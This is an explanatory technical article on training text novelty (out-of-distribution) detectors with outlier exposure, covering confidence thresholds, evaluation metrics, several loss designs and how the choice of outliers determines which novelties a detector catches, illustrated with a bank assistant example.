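# Training text novelty detectors on outliers: auxiliary corpora and examples written by language models

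## What is a text novelty detector, and why train it on outliers?

A text novelty detector is a program that decides whether an incoming text belongs to the kinds of text that a system's developers trained it to handle. Text that belongs is *in-scope*, and an input that turns up in use and does not belong is a *novelty*. Developers can build a better detector by training it on *outliers*, examples of text that does not belong, which they take from some other body of text or, more recently, have a language model write. This technique is called *outlier exposure*, and the collection of outliers is the *outlier set*. Most of the difficulty comes from having to choose the outliers before release, when developers have not yet seen the novelties that users will submit.

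Research on this problem goes by several names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that researchers use these names interchangeably even though the set-ups differ. Papers on text mostly use the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", or "out-of-scope" when the texts are requests to an assistant.

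Suppose a bank's assistant handles requests about account balances, transfers and lost cards. It receives "What's my balance?", "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "How do I balance on the river bank?" The first is in-scope. The other two are novelties, and the last is the kind that researchers deliberately write to resemble in-scope requests. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* that novelties are inevitable because few users know exactly what an assistant covers. Their dataset, CLINC150, contains 22,500 in-scope requests in 150 classes and 1,200 out-of-scope ones, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

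### Why a classifier accepts text that does not belong

Such an assistant is built around a classifier, which assigns each text to one class from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the river-bank question scores 5 for balance, 1 for transfer and 0 for lost card, the probability of balance is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 98%. The three probabilities always add up to 100%, so no probability is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the scores, so −5, −9 and −10 give the same 98%. A text that fits all three classes badly can therefore still be classified as a balance request with near certainty.

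Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested the extreme case by splitting the 150 classes of CLINC150 into two imaginary apps of 75 classes each and training RoBERTa, a small pretrained language network, on only one app. It classified 96.8% of that app's requests correctly but none of the other's, because it had no output for any of the other app's labels.

The highest of the probabilities is the classifier's *confidence*, and the simplest novelty detector compares it with a *threshold*. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) writes the score of a text x as s(x) = max p(y = k | x), taken over the known classes k. The detector flags x as novel if s(x) falls below a threshold γ. The system then *abstains*, which means that it shows a fallback message or passes the request to a person instead of acting on any known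 class. Suppose the balance request gets a confidence of 99%, the weather question 45% and the river-bank question 98%. With the threshold at 70%, the assistant answers the balance request and abstains on the weather question, but wrongly answers the river-bank question with an account balance.

The numbers are invented, but the failure is common. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute it to training, which rewards a classifier for learning the features that separate its classes from one another but not the features that separate all of them from everything else. The word "balance" helps the bank's classifier tell a balance request from a transfer. "River" never occurs in the bank's training data, so nothing in training teaches the classifier to give it any weight.

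Most of their experiments use images, but one uses text. It tests BART, another pretrained language network, after training on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to keep 95% of in-scope pairs, detectors based on confidence and related scores still accepted more than 92% of the pairs from QNLI, where one member of each pair is a question, and more than 95% of those from SNLI. The SNLI figure is weaker evidence against these scores, because SNLI has the same task and labels as Multi-NLI, and a classifier may well get those pairs right.

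Low confidence can also mislead. "Send 200 to savings and tell me what's left" is in scope, but the classifier splits its probability between transfer and balance. A confidence threshold can't distinguish this ambiguity between known labels from novelty.

Larson and colleagues also tried a *reject class*, an extra output that means "none of the known classes", and a separate yes-or-no detector that runs before the classifier. Both need outliers for training, whereas a threshold needs them only if developers use them to set the cut-off. With BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, a threshold gave 96.2% accuracy on in-scope requests but caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones.

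Small classifiers have improved little since then. In the 2026 comparison by Rodrigues and Vas, RoBERTa trained with a reject class and 250 outliers caught 58.1% of out-of-scope requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, caught 85.6% with no training on the task, using only a prompt that listed the classes. But it was less accurate on in-scope requests (89.2% against 96.0%) and took about a second per request, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa. For an assistant that handles many requests, these drawbacks are a reason to keep improving the small detector.

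### Measuring a detector

A *false alarm* is an in-scope text that the detector flags as novel, and a *miss* is a novel text that it accepts. Larson and colleagues consider misses worse for an assistant, because the user gets a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only triggers the fallback message.

Say the bank tests its detector on nine requests:

| | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Five in-scope requests | 99%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 55% |
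| Four novelties | 98% (river bank), 60%, 45% (weather), 30% |

At a threshold of 70%, the detector flags one in five in-scope requests (a false alarm rate of 20%) and accepts one in four novelties (a miss rate of 25%). Papers often report the share of novelties caught, here 75%, as out-of-scope *recall*.

Unlike those rates, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random novelty gets a higher novelty score than a random in-scope text. When confidence is the measure, a higher novelty score means lower confidence. Five in-scope requests and four novelties make 20 pairs. The river-bank question has the lower confidence in one of its five pairs, the 60% novelty in four, and the other two novelties in all five. That makes 15 of 20 pairs, or an AUROC of 75%. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%.

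AUROC does not reflect how rare novelties are, and in use they may be very rare. If 20 of 1,000 requests are novelties, the bank's detector at its 70% threshold catches 15 of them but also turns away 196 customers with in-scope questions. Its *precision*, the share of flagged texts that are novelties, is then 7%. Some papers therefore also report AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which depends on the mix of the test set. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which introduced the technique, fixes that mix at one novelty to five in-scope examples.

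Papers use "false positive rate" in two opposite senses, depending on whether they treat novelties or in-scope texts as the positives. Hendrycks and colleagues treat novelties as the positives. For text they report FPR90, the share of in-scope texts that raise a false alarm when the threshold is strict enough to catch 90% of novelties. Arora and colleagues use the same measure at 95% and call it FAR95. Li and colleagues treat in-scope texts as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of novelties accepted at the threshold that keeps 95% of in-scope texts. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines it the same way. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reports a "false alarm rate" called FAR@95 that counts accepted novelties, which are misses, so it measures the opposite error from Arora and colleagues' FAR95 despite the nearly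 identical name.

The two senses can give very different numbers for the same detector. Because the example has only nine requests, it is simplest to compare them with both targets set to 100%. To catch every novelty, the bank must set its threshold above 98%, which flags four of the five in-scope requests (80%). To keep every in-scope request, it must lower the threshold to 55%, which accepts two of the four novelties (50%). *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), a study of image classifiers, criticizes papers for switching between the definitions "without explicit clarification" and reports both. On one set of texture images, a single detector accepted 46% of novelties when it kept 95% of in-scope images, and flagged 67% of in-scope images when it caught 95% of novelties. Lower is better in both senses, so a reader who assumes the wrong one can't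 tell from the numbers alone.

### Kinds of novelty

*Far* text comes from a clearly different domain, as the weather question does. *Near-scope* text is out of scope but resembles in-scope text in topic, wording or style. The river-bank question is near-scope because of its wording. A question about mortgage rates, for which the bank's assistant has no class, would be near-scope because of its topic. Scope depends on the system. Liu and colleagues give the example of an assistant that handles only transfers, for which "What is in my bank accounts?" is a novelty.

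Liu and colleagues found near novelties harder to detect than far ones. They used LLaMA language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, without further training, and scored each text by how far the model's internal representation of it was from those of in-scope texts. On far novelties, the AUROC was at least 99% at every model size. For a near-scope test, they took the banking requests in CLINC150 and treated half the classes as in-scope and the other half as novelties. The AUROC of the distance scores fell to between 89% and 96%, while plain confidence scores reached 72% to 82%. They also cite near-perfect results on far novelties for the much smaller RoBERTa, so detecting far novelties does not seem to require a large model.

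Shifts also differ in what has changed. In a *semantic shift*, the meaning or class is new, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. In a *background shift*, the style or source changes while the classes stay the same, as when a classifier of film reviews gets book reviews. A bank customer's message "yo whats left in my acct" is also a background shift, because it asks for a balance in an unusual style, and the bank would presumably still want to answer it.

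Confidence responds to these two shifts very differently, and Arora and colleagues give a short derivation of why. Split a text into semantic features, which vary with the class, and background features, which do not. By Bayes' rule,

p(class | text) ∝ p × p(meaning | class) × p(class).

The background is equally likely under every class, so its factor cancels and an ideal classifier's confidence does not depend on it. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, but the pattern held in their experiments. They compared RoBERTa's confidence with a score from the language model GPT-2 that measures how improbable a whole text is. With five news topics in scope and the rest as novelties, confidence had the higher AUROC, 78.9% against 60.2% for the GPT-2 score. With film reviews in scope and Yelp business reviews as novelties, confidence fell to 57.5% and the GPT-2 score reached 98.7%.

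The 57.5% is less of a failure than it looks, because the film-review classifier labeled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% it managed on film reviews. Its confidence was justified, and a detector that flagged the Yelp reviews would have discarded correct answers. Whether a background shift should count as a novelty depends on what the system is for and can't be determined from a score.

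### What outliers add

The best decision about whether a text x is novel depends on how likely x is among both novel and in-scope texts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is novel rises with the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | in-scope). In-scope data, however plentiful, only helps estimate the denominator.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with texts reduced to a single number. In-scope values follow a bell curve around 0 and novelties a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based only on a perfect model of the in-scope curve flags values far from 0 on either side, with an AUROC of 86%. But most novelties are above 0, so the best rule is to flag large values, which gives an AUROC of 92%. No amount of in-scope data would show that this rule is better, but a sample of outliers from around 2 would.

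In the bank's case, training on an outlier such as "How do I balance on a beam?" encourages the detector to use the words around "balance", whereas training on the three known classes alone does not. (The next section explains how the training loss does this.) Outliers let developers directly supply knowledge of how novelties differ, which Arora and colleagues say must otherwise come from assumptions built into the detector.

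Training on outliers can make a detector worse if they differ from the novelties it meets in real use. Suppose the developers in the one-number example collect outliers around 2, but the real novelties lie around −2. The rule "large means novel" now scores 8%, far worse than guessing, while the detector trained without outliers still scores 86%. Text is much more complex than a single number, and an actual mismatch may be less severe, but the danger is the same.

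Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the outliers a detector will meet in real use are hard to know in advance. They kept their training outliers separate from the novelties in their tests, betting that cues learned from one varied set would carry over to others. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warned that training outliers may not match those in the application, so tests built from only two datasets can make detectors look too good. Li and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that a reject class works only when its training examples closely resemble the later novelties, a condition they call "often unrealistic". The bank can anticipate questions about the weather and put a few hundred of them in its outlier set, but it can't include requests that nobody there has thought of.

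## How does training on outliers change a detector?

Suppose the bank's developers have collected a few hundred outliers and have added a fourth class, PIN change, to balance, transfer and lost card. Ordinary training repeats one small step thousands of times. The training program runs a batch of labeled requests through the network, computes a *loss* (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are) and shifts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers it. Outlier exposure adds a batch of outliers to each step and a second term to the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues give a general form, which for most designs amounts to

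total loss = average of L(x, y) over in-scope texts + λ × average of L_out(x′) over outliers.

L is the usual classification loss, −log p(y | x), where y is the correct class and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 100%, and it grows as that probability falls. The designs below differ mainly in L_out. The weight λ controls how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 1.0 for text and 0.5 for images, and classification accuracy barely changed at these values. The outliers need no label other than "outlier".

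### Pushing outliers toward equal probabilities

The original loss for classifiers rewards the network for giving every known class the same probability on an outlier. With K classes, it is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution:

L_out(x′) = −(1/K) × [log p(1 | x′) + … + log p(K | x′)].

Here is one step for the bank, with two labeled requests and two outliers:

| Text | Balance, transfer, lost card, PIN | Loss |
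|---|---|---|
| "What's my balance?" (balance) | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.11 |
| "I can't find my card" (lost card) | 0.10, 0.05, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.22 |
| "How do I balance on a beam?" (outlier) | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.46 |
| "Will it snow tomorrow?" (outlier) | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.44 |

The in-scope losses average 0.16 and the outlier losses average 2.45, so with λ = 1 the total is 2.61. An outlier's loss can't fall below log 4, or about 1.39, which it reaches when all four classes get a probability of 0.25. The snow question's loss is already close to this minimum, and most of the loss that training can still remove comes from the beam question.

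The slope of this loss with respect to the score of class k is p(k | x′) − 1/K. For the beam question, the slope is +0.72 for balance and −0.24 for each of the other three classes, so the step lowers the balance score and raises the others. The slopes for the snow question are much smaller, +0.15 and −0.05.

Training on an outlier that contains "balance" makes the network use the words around it. A very simple network might compute its balance score by adding up one weight per word. Training on "What's my balance?" raises the weights of "what's", "my" and "balance". Training on the outlier, a question about a balance beam, lowers the weights of all its words, including "balance" and "beam". Over many steps, the changes to the weight of "balance" partly cancel, while the weight of "my" mostly rises and the weight of "beam" only falls. A real network combines words in more complicated ways,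 but it too can lower both losses only by using something that differs between the two texts.

After training, the detector can still use confidence as its score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that cross-entropy to the uniform distribution worked better on images, because it takes all the classes into account. Cross-entropy also helps with the ambiguity problem from the previous section. Suppose "Send 200 to savings and tell me what's left" gets class probabilities of (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) and a novelty gets (0.49, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17). Both have a confidence of 0.49, but the cross-entropy is 2.66 for the ambiguous request and 1.51 for the novelty, whose probabilities are much closer to uniform.

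The same idea works for a detector without classes, such as a language model that scores how improbable a text is. Hendrycks and colleagues train the model to assign equal probability to every possible next word in outlier texts.

### Adding a reject class

A classifier with a reject class has K + 1 outputs, and its developers label every outlier K + 1. The loss on an outlier is then ordinary classification loss:

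L_out(x′) = −log p(K + 1 | x′).

If the model gives the beam question a probability of 0.93 for balance, 0.04 for the reject class and 0.01 for each of the other classes, the loss is 3.22. The loss falls to zero as the reject probability approaches 100%. In-scope requests also train the reject output, because raising the probability of the correct class lowers the probabilities of all the others, including the reject class.

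Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) favor this design in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, partly because it needs no new loss function and no λ. But if developers pool the outliers with the in-scope texts, the number of outliers has much the same effect as λ. Intent classifiers, which identify what a user wants, often use a reject class, as in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021).

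A geometric objection to the reject class is that the last layer computes the reject score by comparing the text's internal features with a single learned direction, so a novelty whose features point in another direction may get a low score, however strange it is. The uniform loss does not require all novelties to share a direction. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge the objection and answer it with experiments in which the reject class detected many kinds of unfamiliar images well.

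The detector can also use the known classes as evidence. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives what a perfectly trained network would output. Let q be the probability that a given text came from the in-scope data and not from the outlier set. The ideal reject probability is 1 − q, and the ideal probability of each known class is q times what an ordinary classifier would give it. The highest known-class probability is therefore low if the text looks like an outlier or if it fits no single class well.

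The second condition helps when a novelty resembles none of the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with thresholds that kept 95% of in-scope images. A threshold on the reject output accepted 72% of near novelties, while one on the highest known-class probability accepted 55%. On photographs of house numbers, which are much farther from the in-scope images, the reject output did better, accepting 2% against 8%. They recommend the known-class score when developers don't know what the novelties will be. *DROID* (2025), a recent intent detector with a reject class, also has a confidence threshold, which its developers set using only in-scope data.

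### Adding a yes-or-no output to a frozen classifier

Developers who already have a good classifier may not want to change it. They can freeze its weights and train a small extra output, a *binary head*, that only estimates whether a text is novel. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, write this as

p(novel | x) = σ(w · φ(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

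φ(x) is the list of numbers with which the frozen classifier represents the text, and w is a list of weights, the only thing that training changes. The loss is −log p(novel | x′) for an outlier and −log(1 − p(novel | x)) for an in-scope text. If w · φ(x) comes to 2, the probability of novelty is 0.88, which costs 0.13 if the text is an outlier and 2.13 if it is in-scope.

The classifier's class predictions do not change. The in-scope texts need no class labels and can differ from the texts used to train the classifier. Abbas and colleagues applied the design to a reward model, a network that scores a language model's responses during training, and did not need the reward model's original training data.

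However, the head can use only the classifier's existing features. If the bank's classifier represents the river-bank question and a real balance request almost identically, no choice of w will separate them. Training the yes-or-no output and the classifier together avoids this limit, because training on the outliers can then change the features too. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two together on CIFAR-10, the yes-or-no output accepted 19.6% of novelties, compared with 23.5% for a separate yes-or-no network. That separate network was a second full network, so the comparison does not measure how much worse a head on frozen features performs.

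### Setting an energy gap

*Energy* keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. With scores f₁ to f_K, it is

E(x) = −log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K),

which comes to −5.02 for the scores (5, 1, 0) and +4.98 for (−5, −9, −10), although both give the same confidence. A higher energy suggests a novelty.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, turned this score into a training loss with two limits. In-scope examples should have an energy below m_in, and outliers an energy above a higher limit, m_out:

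L_energy = average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over in-scope examples + average of max(0, m_out − E(x′))² over outliers.

This replaces the outlier term in the total loss, with λ = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the best limits were −23 and −5. An in-scope example with an energy of −20 then costs 3² = 9, an outlier at −12 costs 7² = 49, and an outlier at −3 costs nothing. (The paper's main text swaps the names of the two limits when it lists the values tried. With the limits swapped, every energy from −23 to −5 would be free for both kinds of example, and the loss would create no gap.)

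Adding the same amount to every class score changes the energy but not the class probabilities. In principle, the network can therefore create an energy gap between normal examples and outliers without making its class predictions less certain. The method comes from image classification, but *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (2021) applied the same loss to networks that process source code.

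### Penalizing only outliers that outrank in-scope text

The uniform loss keeps pushing until an outlier's probabilities are equal. For a detector with a confidence threshold, it would be enough for outliers to have lower confidence than in-scope texts. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, built a loss on this weaker requirement. Writing c(x) for confidence, the *contrastive confidence loss* compares an outlier x′ with an in-scope text x:

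L_pair(x, x′) = max(0, c(x′) − c(x)).

When an outlier with a confidence of 0.60 is paired with an in-scope text at 0.90, the loss is zero. If the outlier is at 0.90 and the in-scope text at 0.70, the loss is 0.20, and the training step lowers the outlier's confidence and raises the in-scope text's. The program averages the loss over every pair of an outlier and an in-scope text in the step. Xu and colleagues used 40 texts of each kind, which makes 1,600 pairs. They set λ to 1.0, a choice they call arbitrary.

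The loss compares the same pairs of in-scope texts and outliers that AUROC counts. It reaches zero when no outlier in the batch has higher confidence than any in-scope text, which means an AUROC of 100% on that batch, ignoring ties. But the loss doesn't require a gap between the two groups. If every in-scope text is at 0.95 and every outlier at 0.94, the loss is zero, even though a small change in wording could put a novel text on the wrong side of the threshold.

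### What happens to in-scope requests

Training with outliers usually has little effect on accuracy on ordinary test data. In tests by Liu, Owens and colleagues, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.2% before training with outliers, 5.3% after the uniform loss and 4.9% after the energy loss. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error rate rose from 24.0% to 24.3% with the uniform loss and 24.6% with the energy loss.

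Training on outliers may hurt performance more on in-scope inputs in an unusual style. Li and colleagues trained one image classifier normally and another with the uniform loss, then tested both on images of known classes whose style had changed. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%. They attribute the drop to training the network to be uncertain on a wide range of inputs, some of which resemble legitimate but unusual ones. The bank might see the same effect with "yo whats left in my acct" if its outliers are mostly informal web text.

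Mislabeled outliers cause a different problem, particularly when a language model writes them. Suppose "How much money have I got?" ends up in the outlier set, although it is a balance request. If equally many texts like it appear among the labeled requests, q is 0.5. The ideal output under the uniform loss, as Bitterwolf and colleagues derive it, is

p(k | x) = q × p_in(k | x) + (1 − q) / K,

where p_in is the ordinary classifier's probability. That gives balance 0.625 and each other class 0.125. The label is still right, but the confidence is low enough to raise a false alarm at the bank's threshold of 70%. With a reject class, balance and "none of these" get 0.5 each. The energy loss would put the request halfway between the two limits, at −14 with the CIFAR-10 values, and leave the class probabilities alone.

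The uniform loss can do worse when labeled data is scarce, because a customer's request may then resemble several mislabeled outliers and no labeled request. Its q is close to zero, so all four probabilities are close to 0.25 and the most probable class is almost arbitrary.

The contrastive loss is zero for the mislabeled request if it gets 0.85 while the in-scope texts in the batch get 0.90 or more, so training doesn't push the request toward 0.25. Xu and colleagues tested this by mixing in-scope questions into a clean outlier set. As the share of in-scope questions grew, accuracy fell under the uniform loss but held steady under the contrastive loss. With clean outliers, however, the uniform loss gave the better detector.

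| Design | In-scope predictions | Data needed | A mislabeled outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform loss | Can change; confidence falls near outliers | Labeled in-scope texts, outliers | Flattens the probabilities and can change the label |
| Reject class | Can change; some requests go to the reject class | Labeled in-scope texts, outliers | Draws similar requests into the reject class |
| Binary head, frozen classifier | Class labels stay the same | A trained classifier, unlabeled in-scope texts, outliers | Can cause false alarms, but no wrong labels |
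| Energy loss | Ideally the same; small changes in practice | Labeled in-scope texts, outliers, validation data for the limits | Raises the energy of similar requests |
| Contrastive loss | Can change, but with less pressure | Labeled in-scope texts, outliers | Costs nothing if its confidence is below that of in-scope texts |

### How much the choice of loss matters

Early results conflicted on which design detects novelties best. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a reject class performed worse than the uniform loss, but Thulasidasan and colleagues found the opposite. They tested detectors with CIFAR-10 in scope and photographs of scenes as novelties. When set to catch 95% of the novelties, their reject class flagged 0.1% of in-scope images, compared with 12.1% for the uniform loss. But they took the 12.1% from the earlier paper, so other differences in training may explain part of the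 gap.

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed most of those differences by using the same network and almost the same training schedule for each design. Averaged over five image classification settings, detectors that kept 95% of in-scope images accepted 19.5% of novelties with the uniform loss, 19.3% with a reject class and 18.4% with a jointly trained yes-or-no output combined with the classifier. Without outliers, they accepted 60.8%. These results suggest that training on outliers matters far more than which loss is used. Results for the energy loss are consistent with this, because its rank varies between experiments. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained with it accepted fewer novelties than those trained with the uniform loss in tests by Liu, Owens and colleagues (3.3% against 8.5%), but more in tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues (18.6% against 15.2%), which used other outliers and other novelties.

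It is less certain that the same holds for text, which researchers have studied much less than images, according to *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025). One comparison suggests that a reject class can make a detector worse at classifying known classes. In tests on *MIntRec2.0* (2024), a dataset of conversations for recognizing what speakers intend, a reject class lowered in-scope classification scores by about 10% compared with outlier exposure that kept only the known classes, and raised the out-of-scope F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only about 2 points in most cases.

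### Fine-tuning or training from the start

Developers can train a new classifier with outliers from the start, or train it normally and then briefly continue training with outliers. The second option, *fine-tuning*, takes less compute. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks as text classifiers for five passes through the in-scope data, then fine-tuned them with outliers for two more. Each fine-tuning pass was only as long as a pass through the in-scope data, so it did not have to cover the whole outlier set.

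On CIFAR-10, training from the start gave better results:

| | Classification error | In-scope images flagged when catching 95% of novelties |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 5.2% | 34.9% |
| Fine-tuned with outliers | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| Outliers from the start | 4.3% | 6.2% |

Fine-tuning achieved most of the reduction in false alarms. Training from the start also lowered the classification error, perhaps because the outliers influenced the features as the model learned them. Hendrycks and colleagues still used fine-tuning in their main experiments, because training from the start takes more time and sometimes more memory.

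They did not report the same comparison for text, and it would mean something different today because most text classifiers now begin as pretrained networks such as BERT, which have already learned general features from large amounts of text. For these networks, "from the start" means from the first step of training on the bank's own classes. Xu and colleagues trained BERT this way, on in-scope texts and outliers together, for 5,000 steps. Training took about half an hour on one graphics card, twice as long as training without outliers.

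## Why does the choice of outliers decide which novelties are caught?

Outlier exposure trains a detector to recognize texts that are more common in its outlier set than among in-scope texts. The detector may therefore miss a novelty that resembles nothing in the outlier set, or flag a valid but unusual request as novel. Both errors follow from the loss itself, so even a network that minimized it perfectly could make them.

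### The best possible output

Take a single text x, which may turn up in training as an in-scope request, as an outlier or as both. Let p_in(x) be how common it is among in-scope texts, p_out(x) how common it is in the outlier set, and p(y | x) the probability that its label is y when it is in scope. If the classifier gives class y the probability f_y, the text contributes this much to the total loss when developers use the uniform loss for outliers:

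−p_in(x) × Σ p(y | x) log f_y − λ p_out(x) × Σ (1/K) log f_y.

Both sums run over the K known classes and contain the same logarithms, so they combine into −Σ w_y log f_y, with

w_y = p_in(x) p(y | x) + λ p_out(x) / K.

At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one class to another no longer changes the loss, which requires w_y / f_y to be the same for every class. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to the weights w_y, and dividing by the total weight, so that they add up to 1, gives

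f_y = [p_in(x) p(y | x) + λ p_out(x) / K] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)].

This is the formula from the previous section that Bitterwolf and colleagues derived, with q written out as p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)].

For the bank's four classes, with λ = 1 and a text whose class would be certain if it were in scope, the best confidence is:

| Where the text occurs | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Only among in-scope texts | 1.00 |
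| Twice as common among in-scope texts as among outliers | 0.75 |
| Equally common in both | 0.625 |
| Only among outliers | 0.25 |
| In neither | Not determined |

At the bank's threshold of 70%, the assistant accepts such a text only if it is more than 1.5 times as common among in-scope texts as in the outlier set. Doubling λ raises that figure to 3 but doesn't change how the texts rank by confidence, so adjusting λ can't make up for outliers of the wrong kind. Adding more outliers of the same kind doesn't help much either. The loss averages over the outlier set, so ten thousand weather questions give the same training target as one thousand, with less sampling error.

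The formula gives "Will it rain tomorrow?" 0.25 because the developers put weather questions in the outlier set. It doesn't measure how strange a text is. If they had collected only football questions as outliers, the weather question would occur in neither set, the formula would give 0/0, and the training loss would be the same whatever the detector's output for that question.

Changing the loss does not remove the dependence on the choice of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that a reject output, a yes-or-no output and an energy score, if perfectly trained, all rank texts by the ratio of p_in to p_out. Even a detector that uses no outliers and flags inputs with a low p_in(x) has an implicit outlier set. It ranks inputs exactly as a perfectly trained classifier would if its outliers were uniform noise, in which every possible input is equally likely.

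Noise is a poor outlier set. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from noise. It did so perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other kinds of image was 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Although noise could in principle produce any photograph, a recognizable one is so improbable that it never appears in training.

The formula also implies that, under the uniform loss, no choice of outliers can keep one kind of in-scope text from being confused with novel text. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best output for a photo of that side is 1/K for each of the K countries. If the outliers are poker chips, the best output for them is also 1/K, so confidence can't separate the two, though a reject class can. The bank would have the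 same problem with "I need some help" if customers with all four kinds of request sent it equally often.

### Novelties that no outlier resembles

The network's output for a new text depends on the features it shares with the training texts, including the outliers. The simple network from the previous section adds up one weight per word, so training on outliers like "Will it rain tomorrow?" lowers the weights of "rain" and "tomorrow". "What's my mortgage rate?" contains neither word, but it does contain "what's" and "my", whose weights rose during training on balance requests. The network may therefore classify it as a balance request with high confidence.

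Bitterwolf and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how badly such extrapolation can go. They kept CIFAR-10 in scope and used photographs of house numbers as the only outliers. These are the resulting AUROCs, with an ordinary classifier's confidence for comparison:

| Novelties | No outliers | House numbers, yes-or-no output | House numbers, uniform loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
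| Smooth noise | 78.3% | 98.9% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.8% | 55.2% | 88.3% |
| OpenImages (varied photographs) | 83.2% | 48.6% | 83.0% |
| Classrooms | 91.6% | 37.3% | 91.7% |

The yes-or-no output was perfect on the outliers it had trained on but near or below chance on most other photographs. Smooth noise was an exception, perhaps because blurred patches of color have something in common with house numbers. The uniform loss did much less damage because confidence also reflects how well an image fits one of the known classes. But on the three kinds of ordinary photograph in the table, the classifier trained with this loss was at most half a point better than one that had seen no outliers.

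The choice of outliers also affects how well near novelties are caught. At a threshold that kept 95% of in-scope images, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outliers accepted 60% of CIFAR-100 images. Training with the uniform loss on varied photographs from OpenImages lowered this share only to 54%. In another experiment, outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 came, lowered it from 63% to 26%. The two experiments differed slightly in how they altered training images, but the classifiers without outliers performed about equally well, so most of the difference probably comes from the outliers. A broad outlier set can also give no improvement on near novelties. When CIFAR-100 was in scope and CIFAR-10 supplied the novelties, training on OpenImages with the uniform loss left the AUROC at 76%, the same as without outliers, and the yes-or-no output scored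 48%.

Outliers do not always have to resemble the novelties. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of house numbers with natural photographs as outliers and tested it on icons such as emojis. At a threshold that caught 95% of the icons, training with the outliers cut the share of house numbers wrongly flagged from 11.4% to 0.3%. However, in tests on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection of most novelties with new classes but not of the handwritten digits in MNIST, probably because the digits differ so much from natural photographs.

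Variety in the outlier set seems to make such transfer more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes. The average AUPR was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively, and adding more classes barely helped.

Yao, Han and colleagues explain in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) why varied outliers should help. Many detectors can fit the same training data equally well but disagree about inputs the data does not cover. For example, if the training outliers are all questions about weather, a detector that flags only weather questions has zero error on them, and so does one that flags all questions about the outside world. Training then provides no reason to prefer the broader detector. Adding football questions to the outliers rules out the weather-only detector.

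Yao and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on a detector's error. One part of the limit is the largest error on real inputs among the detectors that are ideal for the training data. Adding new kinds of outlier can reduce this part and never increases it, but training longer on the same outliers can't reduce it. The proof assumes that all the outliers are truly out of scope. It also applies only to the limit, so a particular detector may still get worse when its developers add outliers.

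### Making other novelties harder to catch

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that training on an outlier set that leaves out some kinds of novelty can make a detector miss novelties it would have caught if trained without any outliers.

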